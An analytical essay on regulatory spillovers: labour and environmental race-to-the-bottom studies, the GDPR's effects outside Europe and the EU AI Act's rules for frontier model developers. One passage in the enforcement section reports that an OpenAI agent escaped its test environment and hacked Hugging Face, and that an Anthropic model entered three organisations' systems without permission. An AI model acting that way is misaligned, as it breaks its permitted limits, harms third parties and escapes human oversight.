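Using the same index, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) tested whether countries cut their labour standards in response to cuts elsewhere, in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*. Across 135 countries over 17 years, standards moved together. The link was stronger for practices than for laws, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

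Their 2011 version covered 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. If the average score of all other countries, weighted towards large economies, fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41 points. A fall of one standard deviation elsewhere lowered a country's score by 3.8%, or by 5.1% in the half of the sample with weaker standards. The main estimate for laws alone was not statistically significant.

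Greenhill and colleagues found that labour laws rose towards those of export markets, while Davies and Vadlamannati found that enforcement fell as it fell in other countries. Both findings can be true. A foreign buyer can read a country's labour code from abroad, but has to send someone to the factory to find out whether the manager sacks union members. A government can therefore satisfy the buyer by passing strict laws and satisfy the manager by not enforcing them. This explanation fits the 2011 results, in which countries that had ratified the main ILO conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices.

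The evidence for competition is still shaky. In any one year, the average of "all other countries" is nearly the same for every country, so the estimate comes mainly from scores moving together over time. Competition could cause that, but so could a world recession or more thorough reporting of violations. Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a steady trend. When they instead removed everything countries had in common each year, the estimate went from 0.41 to −5.8.

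They consider that second test misleading because each country's score is compared with an average that excludes it. That average is therefore lower for a country with high standards than for one with low standards, which pushes the estimate down. The objection is sound, but it leaves no clear way to separate competition from shared events. Their best evidence for competition is that standards fell at a similar pace in the weaker and stronger halves of the sample, yet countries responded strongly to one another only in the weaker half.

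Neither study measured wages, hours or safety. Janz and Messerschmidt cite warnings that collective rights are a poor stand-in for working conditions because foreign investment may affect the two differently.

### Certificates and conditions of entry

Buyers can sometimes find out how a product was made even when the product itself doesn't show it. ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for environmental management, and certified firms can show their certificates to customers. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had adopted it. This is a California effect for a process standard, and it happened without border controls. But ISO 14001 covers how firms manage their environmental effects and sets no limits on emissions, so wider adoption doesn't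 necessarily reduce pollution.

Clothing and shoe brands have tried something similar with codes of conduct for their suppliers. When Greenhill and colleagues wrote, Nike had fewer than 25,000 employees, while its suppliers employed about 700,000 people in more than 700 factories. Auditors check such factories, but a factory owner who chooses and pays the auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Owners chose and paid their auditors in one scheme against child labour in the Indian carpet industry.

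Governments can also make access to their markets depend on how factories treat workers. Between 1999 and 2004 the United States let Cambodia sell it more textiles and clothing in return for a guarantee that Cambodia would enforce its own labour laws. The industry earned 80% of Cambodia's export income. ILO monitors oversaw the arrangement. Compliance was incomplete, but studies of the programme reported a high level of respect for union rights and working conditions.

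Cambodia depended unusually heavily on one industry and one buyer, and most trade agreements have been less effective than Cambodia's. Greenhill and colleagues found that countries in agreements with enforceable human-rights conditions tended to have better labour laws, but they detected no difference in labour practices.

### Forty environmental policies

Environmental laws in richer countries have clearly become stronger. Holzinger and colleagues tracked 40 policies in 24 industrialised countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2000. The average policy was in force in 11% of the countries in 1970 and 78% in 2000. By then Denmark had adopted 39 of the 40 policies, while the United States had adopted 17, the fewest of any country in the study. The limits set by these policies generally became stricter too.

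To find out why countries became more alike, the study measured how similar each of all 276 pairs of countries became in each decade. The amount of trade between two countries had no significant effect. Countries became more alike when they joined international institutions that could bind them. Joint EU membership added about three percentage points of similarity per decade, though that estimate is less certain. Exchanging information through international bodies also made countries more alike.

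A binding rule can lead more countries to adopt a process standard. For example, an EU directive made limits on sulphur dioxide from large power stations and industrial boilers compulsory by 1990, and the share of countries with such limits rose from 17% in 1970 to 96% in 2000.

Limits on heavy metals in factory wastewater spread almost as widely, from 25% to 96%, although no international law required them. They also became stricter, contrary to what the theory of regulatory competition predicts for a process standard. Case studies attribute this largely to governments learning from one another. Hungary, for example, copied Germany's limits.

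Trade may have had an effect that these statistics can't detect. Governments that expect to undercut one another have a reason to agree on a common rule first, like the two countries in the filter example. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011), who extended the period to 2005, again found a race to the top and reported that governments sought harmonisation when competition was imminent. The trade measure also misses competition between countries that sell to the same third country but hardly trade with each other. Finally, the data cover laws, not what happens in factories, and Holzinger and colleagues warn that a race to the bottom may exist in enforcement.

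### California and factories in other states

California's influence on car exhaust limits did not extend to pollution control in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used each state's pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states followed California's lead. They found that California played at best a minor role, and its immediate neighbours in particular did not seem to follow it. This is to be expected given the difference between rules on products and rules on processes, since California's factory pollution rules do not bind a factory in Nevada, even if it sells everything it makes to Californians.

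US states respond to one another, but researchers disagree about whether they follow stricter states, laxer ones or both. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) summarises the evidence. Fredriksson and Millimet found that pollution-control costs in a state rose after they rose in stricter states, within two years for neighbours and five for states further away, while changes in laxer states had no such effect. Woods found that states cut back their enforcement of mine-safety rules when they enforced more than their competitors, but did not step it up when they enforced less. Konisky's earlier work on the enforcement of three federal pollution laws found that states responded to both stricter and laxer states.

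Konisky then tested whether vulnerable states were more likely to join a race to the bottom. If the theory is right, states with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies, or with industries that can easily move, should respond most to their competitors. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and its effect was modest. In several cases, only the least vulnerable states responded.

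### Why the results differ

The studies often seem to contradict one another because they ask about different influences and measure different things.

| Study | Possible influence on a country or state | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Prakash (2010) | Rivals selling the same goods to the same places | Pollution | Water: up and down; air: only towards more pollution |
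| Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) | Standards in other countries | Labour laws and practices | Standards fall together, mainly in practice |
| Greenhill and colleagues | Export markets | Labour laws and practices | Laws rise; practices barely respond |
| Prakash and Potoski | Export markets | Environmental management certificates | Adoption rises |
| Holzinger and colleagues | Trade partners and international institutions | Environmental laws | Institutions matter; trade does not |
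| Fredriksson and Millimet | California | Cost of pollution control | Little or no influence |

Customers and international institutions mostly raise standards, and the effect is clearest in documents that outsiders can check, such as laws and certificates. Most evidence of downward pressure comes from studies of enforcement or pollution among competitors. There are exceptions, such as Konisky's finding that enforcement both rose and fell.

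Vogel and Kagan wrote that virtually all scholars who had examined the race to the bottom disputed it. Their doubts still seem right for written environmental law in rich countries, but too confident for enforcement, especially of labour rights in poorer countries, where later studies give some support to the idea of a race to the bottom without settling the matter. The evidence for trading up is also weaker for factories than for cars. There is reasonable evidence that strict export markets improve labour laws, but little that they improve the treatment of workers unless someone inspects the factories and makes market access depend on the result.

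More recent evidence from China also suggests that opening to trade need not make factories dirtier. In *China’s Manufacturing Pollution, Environmental Regulation and Trade*, Xie (2024) studied the period from 1998 to 2012, when manufacturing output rose rapidly and sulphur dioxide emissions rose much more slowly. Xie found that both China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the government's 11th Five-Year Plan lowered firms' pollution intensity, the amount they emitted per unit of output. Total emissions still grew because production increased so much.

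## European data-protection law outside Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people. It resembles the process standards for factories, because visitors to a website usually can't see what happens to their data. But the EU can fine a foreign company that mishandles Europeans' data, a power it doesn't have over a foreign steelworks. Writers on digital regulation often treat the GDPR as the model for how a strict rule spreads. Dozens of governments have copied it, but companies have been less willing to give its protections to people outside Europe.

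### What the GDPR requires, and of whom

An organisation needs a legal reason to collect or use personal data. One is the person's consent, which counts only if the organisation has explained each intended use. The person can withdraw it at any time. Another is the organisation's own "legitimate interests", whose limits regulators and courts decide. People can ask what an organisation holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and take a copy to a competitor.

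Under earlier European law, the maximum fine was between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. According to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), the maximum is now €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €2 billion.

An organisation based in the EU must follow the GDPR for everyone whose data it handles, including customers in Kenya or Peru. An organisation based elsewhere must follow it for people in the EU if it aims its products at them or monitors their behaviour. If both the organisation and the person are outside the EU, the GDPR generally doesn't apply. An American website that must follow the GDPR for its French visitors is therefore an example of the de facto effect only if it gives visitors in Ohio the same protection.

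### How many governments have copied it

By March 2025, 172 countries had data-privacy laws (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and since 2020 an average of 5.4 more countries a year have followed. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports a newer count that includes territories as well as countries, in which 179 of 240 jurisdictions had such laws. About 80% of the world's population lives in those 179 jurisdictions.

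Most of these laws predate the GDPR. In MLex's *The GDPR at five*, Greenleaf counted 42 countries that had passed laws since 2017. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf 2025) counts twelve that did so in 2023 and 2024. Even if no country appears in both counts, nearly 120 of the 172 countries with such laws already had one when the GDPR took effect, and more than 25 of those were EU members.

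Resemblance to the GDPR is a better measure of copying than the number of countries with data-protection laws. Greenleaf told MLex that almost all of the 42 newer laws were outside Europe and strongly influenced by the GDPR. Up to 67 countries outside Europe show significant GDPR influence if the count includes laws from the years just before 2018 that anticipated some of its ideas. The total number of countries with laws also leaves out governments that bring an old law closer to the European one, and Greenleaf now considers such revisions more important than first-time laws.

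Brazil's data-protection law, in effect since September 2020, closely resembles the GDPR. Cooley's *Global privacy roundup* lists several similar duties: organisations must have a legal basis for using data, give detailed privacy notices, respond when people exercise their rights, report data breaches and restrict transfers abroad. Freshfields' *Global trends in privacy laws* finds that most privacy laws share these core ideas, but that the extent of individual rights varies widely and many regions have diverged from Europe on the role of consent.

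The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, though several states have passed their own. In *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran argue that California's Consumer Privacy Act, in effect since 2020, has become a rival model to the GDPR. They concluded that the GDPR had influenced companies operating in the United States but, for the most part, not American legislation.

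### Permission for data to flow

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Companies can send data to a country without special authorisation if the European Commission has issued an "adequacy decision", which recognises that the country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without such a decision, according to the law firm CMS, they may generally send data only with appropriate safeguards, and only if people have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. The safeguards are often standard contract clauses approved by the Commission.

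The EU granted Brazil an adequacy decision in January 2026, and Brazil recognised the EU's data protection in return (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The EU had already made 16 such decisions, and Brazil's was part of a broader trade partnership (Duball, *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*). The Commission will review the decision after four years, which gives Brazil a reason to keep its law close to Europe's.

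An adequacy decision differs from the market forces in Bradford's theory because the European Commission grants it to a whole country for having suitable laws and institutions, whether or not any company there has changed its practices on its own. Market forces could still contribute, since a firm that handles data for European clients gains from an adequacy decision and may lobby for a law that would earn one. Counts of privacy laws wouldn't show this, because they don't record who lobbied for the laws.

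The reward of an adequacy decision can't explain most of the copying of the GDPR unless many governments acted in the hope of a decision they have yet to receive. A list by the law firm Conesa Legal includes only nine countries outside Europe with adequacy decisions, compared with the 67 that Greenleaf considered influenced by the GDPR. One of the nine is the United States, whose decision covers only companies that join a special programme. A country can therefore negotiate partial access without copying the law.

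The think tank CEPA says many governments share Europe's concerns about privacy, as well as wanting to keep data flowing. It gives the example of Albania, whose 2024 data-protection law explicitly follows the GDPR. But Albania is also a candidate for EU membership, which would oblige it to adopt EU law anyway. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) criticises the conventional picture of the EU as a "privacy cop" that gets its way through market power, and describes adequacy negotiations as more collaborative than that.

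Countries with similar privacy laws may not enforce them equally. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports on a study of online tracking, which found that a privacy law without active regulators had almost the same effect as no law, with Brazil the clearest example. However, the study identified each country's websites by their national domain, so it may have missed many local sites that use ".com".

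### Rights for Europeans only

In 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof that the GDPR had become a global standard. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) examined whether other companies had done the same by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular in the United States and run from outside the EU, and 336 were popular in Germany or Britain, which was then still an EU member.

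Between April and July 2018, the American policies grew in length by an average of 17% and the European ones by 60%. More than a third of the American sites added no new text. A longer policy did not necessarily help Americans. Pinterest, for example, showed them a policy that listed the rights to see, correct and delete their data, but reserved those rights for users in Europe.

Frankenreiter therefore had people read a random sample of the policies and score them against nine of the GDPR's requirements, with separate scores for European and American visitors. The table gives the results for October 2018.

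| Policies | Average number of requirements met, out of nine | Share of sites meeting more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 96 European sites | 6.13 | 76% |
| 150 American sites, for European visitors | 2.98 | 35% |
| 150 American sites, for American visitors | 1.23 | 7% |

Since April, 44 of the 150 American sites had improved their protection for Americans, while 10 had reduced it. But 58 sites promised Europeans more protection than they promised Americans.

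Frankenreiter also examined which of the 70 American sites that had strengthened protection for at least some users treated everyone alike. If the cost of running two systems explained uniform treatment, it should have been more common among sites with a larger share of European visitors and less common among large sites, which can spread the fixed cost of separation over more users. The share of European visitors had no clear relationship with uniform treatment, and large sites were more likely to choose it. Dating and adult sites were also more likely to do so, probably because their customers care a great deal about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to reassure customers or persuade American regulators that no new law was necessary.

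The evidence on size is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumption that separating users' data costs a large company about as much as a small one. A company with dozens of linked services may find this much harder. Seventy websites are also too few to settle the question.

### One policy for both markets

In *Filling the Void* (2024), Marotta-Wurgler and Davis seem to contradict Frankenreiter's conclusion. They compared the privacy policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. They consider this consistent with firms avoiding the cost of complying with different standards in different parts of the business.

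The two researchers studied 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, their interview with NYU Law. They found that firms were more likely to extend a GDPR protection to Americans when it was cheap to provide. A physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff and in-house lawyers persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously.

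Legal caution could also explain this. The GDPR covers data that a firm uses in connection with the activities of an EU office, even if the firm processes the data elsewhere. Frankenreiter notes that courts had not settled how far this rule extends to customers outside Europe. A firm with an office in Dublin may therefore have applied the GDPR to some Americans in case the law required it, rather than purely by choice.

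### Outside trackers

Companies make promises in their privacy policies, but some changes are visible in the websites themselves. A web page often loads material such as advertisements, videos or visitor-counting scripts from other companies' servers. Each request can give the outside company information about the visitor, and that company may respond with a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the device later.

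Peukert and colleagues recorded requests to outside domains from 110,706 websites about twice a month from May 2017 to November 2018. Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the average site contacted about 15 outside domains. The researchers estimated the immediate change that month, allowing for the trends before and after it.

| Website's location | Main audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
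|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites in the last row had no apparent legal duty to change, yet they also cut their contacts with outside domains. Their cut was more than a quarter as large as that of first-row sites. The effect was brief, and by November 2018 the last-row sites were contacting more outside domains than just before the GDPR. Their use of domains that set cookies also returned to its earlier level, then fell again in October. Sites in all four groups cut back then, shortly after Apple released a browser that blocked many tracking cookies and around the time Firefox did the same, so the second fall may have had little to do with European law.

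The data can't fully separate voluntary changes from those the law required. The researchers inferred each site's audience from its domain, language and incomplete traffic rankings, so some English-language sites in the last row may have had enough European visitors for the GDPR to apply. The study also had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced. The sudden drop in May 2018 makes some effect likely, but 2.2% is a small change.

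### How the three studies fit together

A company can show everyone the same privacy policy, reserve most of the rights in it for Europeans, and still remove a tracker for all visitors. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's 75% figure refers to shared policies, Frankenreiter's scores measure the rights in those policies, and Peukert and colleagues' data cover the use of trackers.

The samples also differ. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis compared firms' American-facing and European-facing sites, while many of Frankenreiter's American sites may have had little business in Europe. Frankenreiter did compare 67 services that ran separate American and European versions of their sites, and about half added noticeably more new text to the European policy than to the American one. But a company that already runs two versions has less to gain from keeping them alike, as Ito and colleagues found with Japanese cars.

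Site popularity also had opposite effects in the two studies. The most visited sites in Frankenreiter's sample were more likely to extend rights to Americans, whereas Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites accounted for most of the drop in trackers. A small site without a legal department may find it easiest to remove a risky tracker for everyone. A large company can pay lawyers to study the law and keep the tracker, and it may gain more from publicly promising equal rights.

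The studies still disagree about how much cost matters. It probably matters for some protections and not others, which would explain why so few companies extended all of them.

### Microsoft and Facebook

In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. They could find out what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. No law required this for most of its customers outside Europe.

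Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada had agreements with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have protected almost 1.9 billion people, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to agreements with its American parent company. The move reduced Facebook's exposure to fines, and those users could no longer complain to Ireland's data-protection regulator or sue in Irish courts.

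Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls and settings everywhere, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to apply the law globally "in spirit". The company was willing to extend some of the product changes to users outside Europe, but not to accept the same legal liability there. The product also differed somewhat, since European users had to turn on facial recognition themselves, while it was on by default for many Americans.

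The contrast with Microsoft is less sharp than the two announcements suggest, because LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, also moved its non-European users from Irish to American contracts that May. LinkedIn said that all users were entitled to the same protections.

A voluntary promise can still have legal force, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. Facebook's handling of facial recognition was part of the case that the company settled for $5 billion in 2019. But companies decide how much to promise, and they can change their policies later. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let users request the deletion of their data. By January 2019, it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

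Such promises may also make a law at home less likely, whereas in Vogel's sequence, firms that already meet a strict rule lobby for it. Davis told NYU Law that voluntary protection could help bring about American privacy legislation, or could weaken reformers' efforts by making a law seem less necessary.

### Dividing a service by location

Bradford considered data privacy a field in which companies often can't separate their markets, or find it too expensive. That has become less true as services have got better at locating their users. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, and a shop or subscription service can check a delivery or billing address. The company can then show different settings in different countries, or withhold a service from a region, as some AI companies have done in Europe.

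A carmaker has to design, test, build and stock a second version of a car, but an online service can often switch a feature on or off according to the account's country, and copying the second version costs almost nothing. The cost of keeping two versions, *F* in the earlier formula, is therefore small for many online features.

The right to have data deleted is an example. Suppose a company has 100 million users outside Europe, 1% of them would ask for deletion each year, and each deletion would cost $10 in staff time and lost advertising. Extending the right to them would cost $10 million a year. If the company can check users' countries for $1 million a year, it saves $9 million a year by limiting the right to users in Europe.

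Other duties are harder to confine to Europe because they affect systems that all users share. To delete one European's data, a company must know where it stores everyone's data and have software that can find it. The GDPR also requires some companies to appoint a data-protection officer, whose advice may influence products sold elsewhere. If a company redesigns a shared database to collect less information, keeping one design may be cheaper than keeping two.

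A website can load trackers only for visitors outside Europe, but this takes extra work, and the trackers' suppliers may change their practices for all customers. Peukert and colleagues found that, after the GDPR took effect, suppliers were more likely to disclose whether they collected and shared personal data. Websites also sent about 6% fewer requests to suppliers that had already said they collected personal data. These changes can affect American visitors even if a website's privacy policy gives them no new rights.

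## The EU AI Act and the companies that build frontier models

An AI company can use a few lines of code to change what its chatbot shows users in Berlin, but the same model usually writes the answers for users in Ohio. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both the model and the services that companies build on it. Its duties for model developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

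### What the Act requires of model developers

The model rules cover "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists what every developer of such a model must do: document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

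Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The Act presumes such risks in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI acting outside human control. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

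These rules bind any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). So when OpenAI tests a model that it sells in France, it is obeying European law, and that alone isn't a de facto effect.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states the duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and a chapter on safety and security for only the most advanced ones. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, and the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories do so. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal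 duties but must prove in another way that it meets them.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). The Commission's current list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. It still hadn't signed by the end of July 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

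Nearly all the leading American developers accepted the safety chapter, but xAI did not accept the other two. This may mean that these companies find promises about safety less burdensome than disclosing their training data or limiting their use of copyrighted work.

### What the Commission can enforce

Until August 2026 the Commission could only talk to developers about their compliance. It can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its evaluators may get access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

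Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025). A company that earns this much in Europe would lose far more by leaving than by paying the largest possible fine. These shares cover all of the companies' products, and an AI developer may depend more or less on Europe, but few large technology firms would give up that much revenue to avoid the cost of compliance.

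The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered some documents before the requests, but the AI Office did not think these were enough.

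Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the EU can regulate a model on sale in Europe but has much less say over how a laboratory in California handles it before release. Importing countries have the same difficulty with foreign factories, but an AI model can do damage in Europe while its developer is still testing it elsewhere.

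The Commission also needs enough staff and resolve to use its powers. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Europe kept its hormone ban through decades of American tariffs, but a fine on an AI company could provoke retaliation against European industries unrelated to AI.

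### What the EU delayed in 2026

The Act also regulates AI systems for particular uses. It classes some as "high-risk", such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and requires their developers to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed these rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The table combines the regulation's changes with the dates the European Commission announced when enforcement began.

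| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
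| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Unchanged |

Lawmakers said that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Companies would have had to obey the rules without knowing in detail how. The amendments also eased some duties permanently. Companies now need only take measures to help their staff learn about AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" also makes clear that AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not become high-risk just because it is part of a regulated product.

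The EU delayed the rules that affect the most companies but kept those for the few that build frontier models. It also added two bans, so the amendments were only partly a retreat.

### Two forecasts from 2022

In August 2022, two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would probably have both de facto and de jure effects. They thought a de facto effect was most likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems, and named medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal technology. They expected less effect on products that companies already tailor to each region, such as credit scoring.

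Engler was more sceptical the same year, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He agreed that the rules for AI in manufactured goods would influence producers worldwide, because a factory saves money by making one version. But he expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards, so Europe would not set the rules alone. He thought high-risk software would follow European rules everywhere only if it was part of an international platform. LinkedIn, for example, recommends job candidates using data from a worldwide network of users, so a separate European model would be hard to build. A firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client or country could follow the Act in Europe and skip the most expensive steps elsewhere.

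Nobody can check most of this yet, because both forecasts were mainly about high-risk systems, whose rules have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest. The forecasts also differed on chatbots. Engler expected most websites to tell users everywhere that they were talking to an AI, since adding a notice is trivial, while Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that such labels would spread. The EU has required these notices only since August 2026.

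The draft Act of 2022 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated that lawmakers might add some. They also suggested that the Act could affect these models even without such rules, because developers sell them to other companies for use in products and might want those products to meet European requirements by default. Neither forecast could therefore assess in detail the part of the Act that the Commission can now enforce, although their reasoning about the cost of separate versions still applies.

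### One model or two

Whether a company extends the Act's protections to the rest of the world depends on how cheaply it can confine each one to Europe.

| Duty or decision | Can the company confine it to Europe? | Likely result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting copyright when choosing training data | Only by training a second model | The same model, with the same training data |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Only by selling a different model elsewhere | The same tested model, though perhaps before the tests are complete |
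| Protecting the model from theft | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy | The same protection |
| Publishing a training-data summary | No, once it is online | Anyone can read it |
| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | Yes | Other governments may learn nothing |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Yes, but showing the notice everywhere is also cheap | Could go either way |
| Features and launch dates | Yes, very cheaply | Different by region |

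Suppose a developer spends $30 million testing a model to sell it in Europe. It pays this once, however many people use the model elsewhere, so *c* in the earlier formula, the cost of compliance for each additional user, is close to zero. Selling an untested model to everyone else would save none of the $30 million, and the developer would also have to pay to train that second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call developing a separate model for another market "early forking."

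If the tests reveal a problem, the developer can retrain the model, which changes it for everyone, or add a filter, which it can switch on only for European users. The EU's new ban on generating intimate images without consent allows either approach. The safeguards that lawmakers suggest include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as screening users' prompts and the system's output. A company has other reasons to block such images everywhere, including laws in other countries. It has a much stronger incentive to limit a filter to Europe if the filter annoys paying customers, for example by also blocking harmless questions about chemistry.

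A developer can also launch a model later in Europe than elsewhere. If it launches in America in March and in Europe in June, it has three more months to prepare what European law requires. American users eventually benefit from any improvement to the model, but during those months they may be using a model that isn't yet ready for the European market. A tanker owner had no such option, because a ship that would need a second hull had to have one before its first voyage.

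The table assumes that the developer wants to sell the model in Europe. The Act's model rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own American offices or sells only outside the EU, so the company could leave such a model untested without breaking European law.

### Summaries of training data

The duty to publish a summary of training data is the easiest to check from outside. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only a few summaries about seven months after the duty took effect, and none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four of the five summaries it assessed passed, including those for the open-source models SmolLM and Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Some of the world's richest companies had not produced an adequate summary, though the task can't have been very difficult,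 since small teams had managed it.

By early August the number of published summaries had risen sharply. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that a research group in Dublin found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. The group thought another 20 models should have had one. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, though Sol may not need its own if it is based on Luna. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had published a summary.

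Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many developers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which edition, so nobody can look up the pages. No developer named the websites its own software collected data from, although the official template calls for this. Some summaries were hard to find, and Google covered a family of models in one document.

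The timing suggests that enforcement mattered. The legal duty was the same in March as in August, but by August the Commission could fine companies that ignored it. Some developers may have needed the time, and the August search may have been more thorough. Still, a company that intended to publish anyway had little reason to wait until the week that fines became possible.

These summaries also have a small effect outside Europe, because an American novelist or newspaper can read the same document as a European one. A developer can't easily publish a document for Europeans alone, whereas under the GDPR a website could promise rights to Europeans and deny them to Americans. But a summary that doesn't name the websites is of little use to a novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from her books.

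### Ninety-six companies abroad

Supporters of the Brussels effect have better-known evidence in *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO of what companies say publicly about how they manage AI. Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that nearly half of the companies citing the AI Act were based outside the EU. The percentages are shares of progressively smaller groups, and this one counts only companies that cite the Act.

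| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the data | | 2,973 |
| Follow a formal AI governance framework | 13% of all companies | 386 |
| Cite the EU AI Act as a framework | 53% of those | 205 |
| Based outside the EU | 47% of those | 96 |

About 96 companies, or 3% of the total, are based outside the EU and cite the Act. Roughly a third of them are American. Hajdari quotes the foundation's conclusion that the effect "is not yet broad-based".

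"Nearly half" is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the companies in the sample are not European. Only 676 are from Europe outside the UK, and some of those, such as Swiss and Norwegian firms, are outside the EU too. At least 16% of the EU companies therefore cite the Act, compared with at most about 4% of companies elsewhere, so a company's location still makes a large difference.

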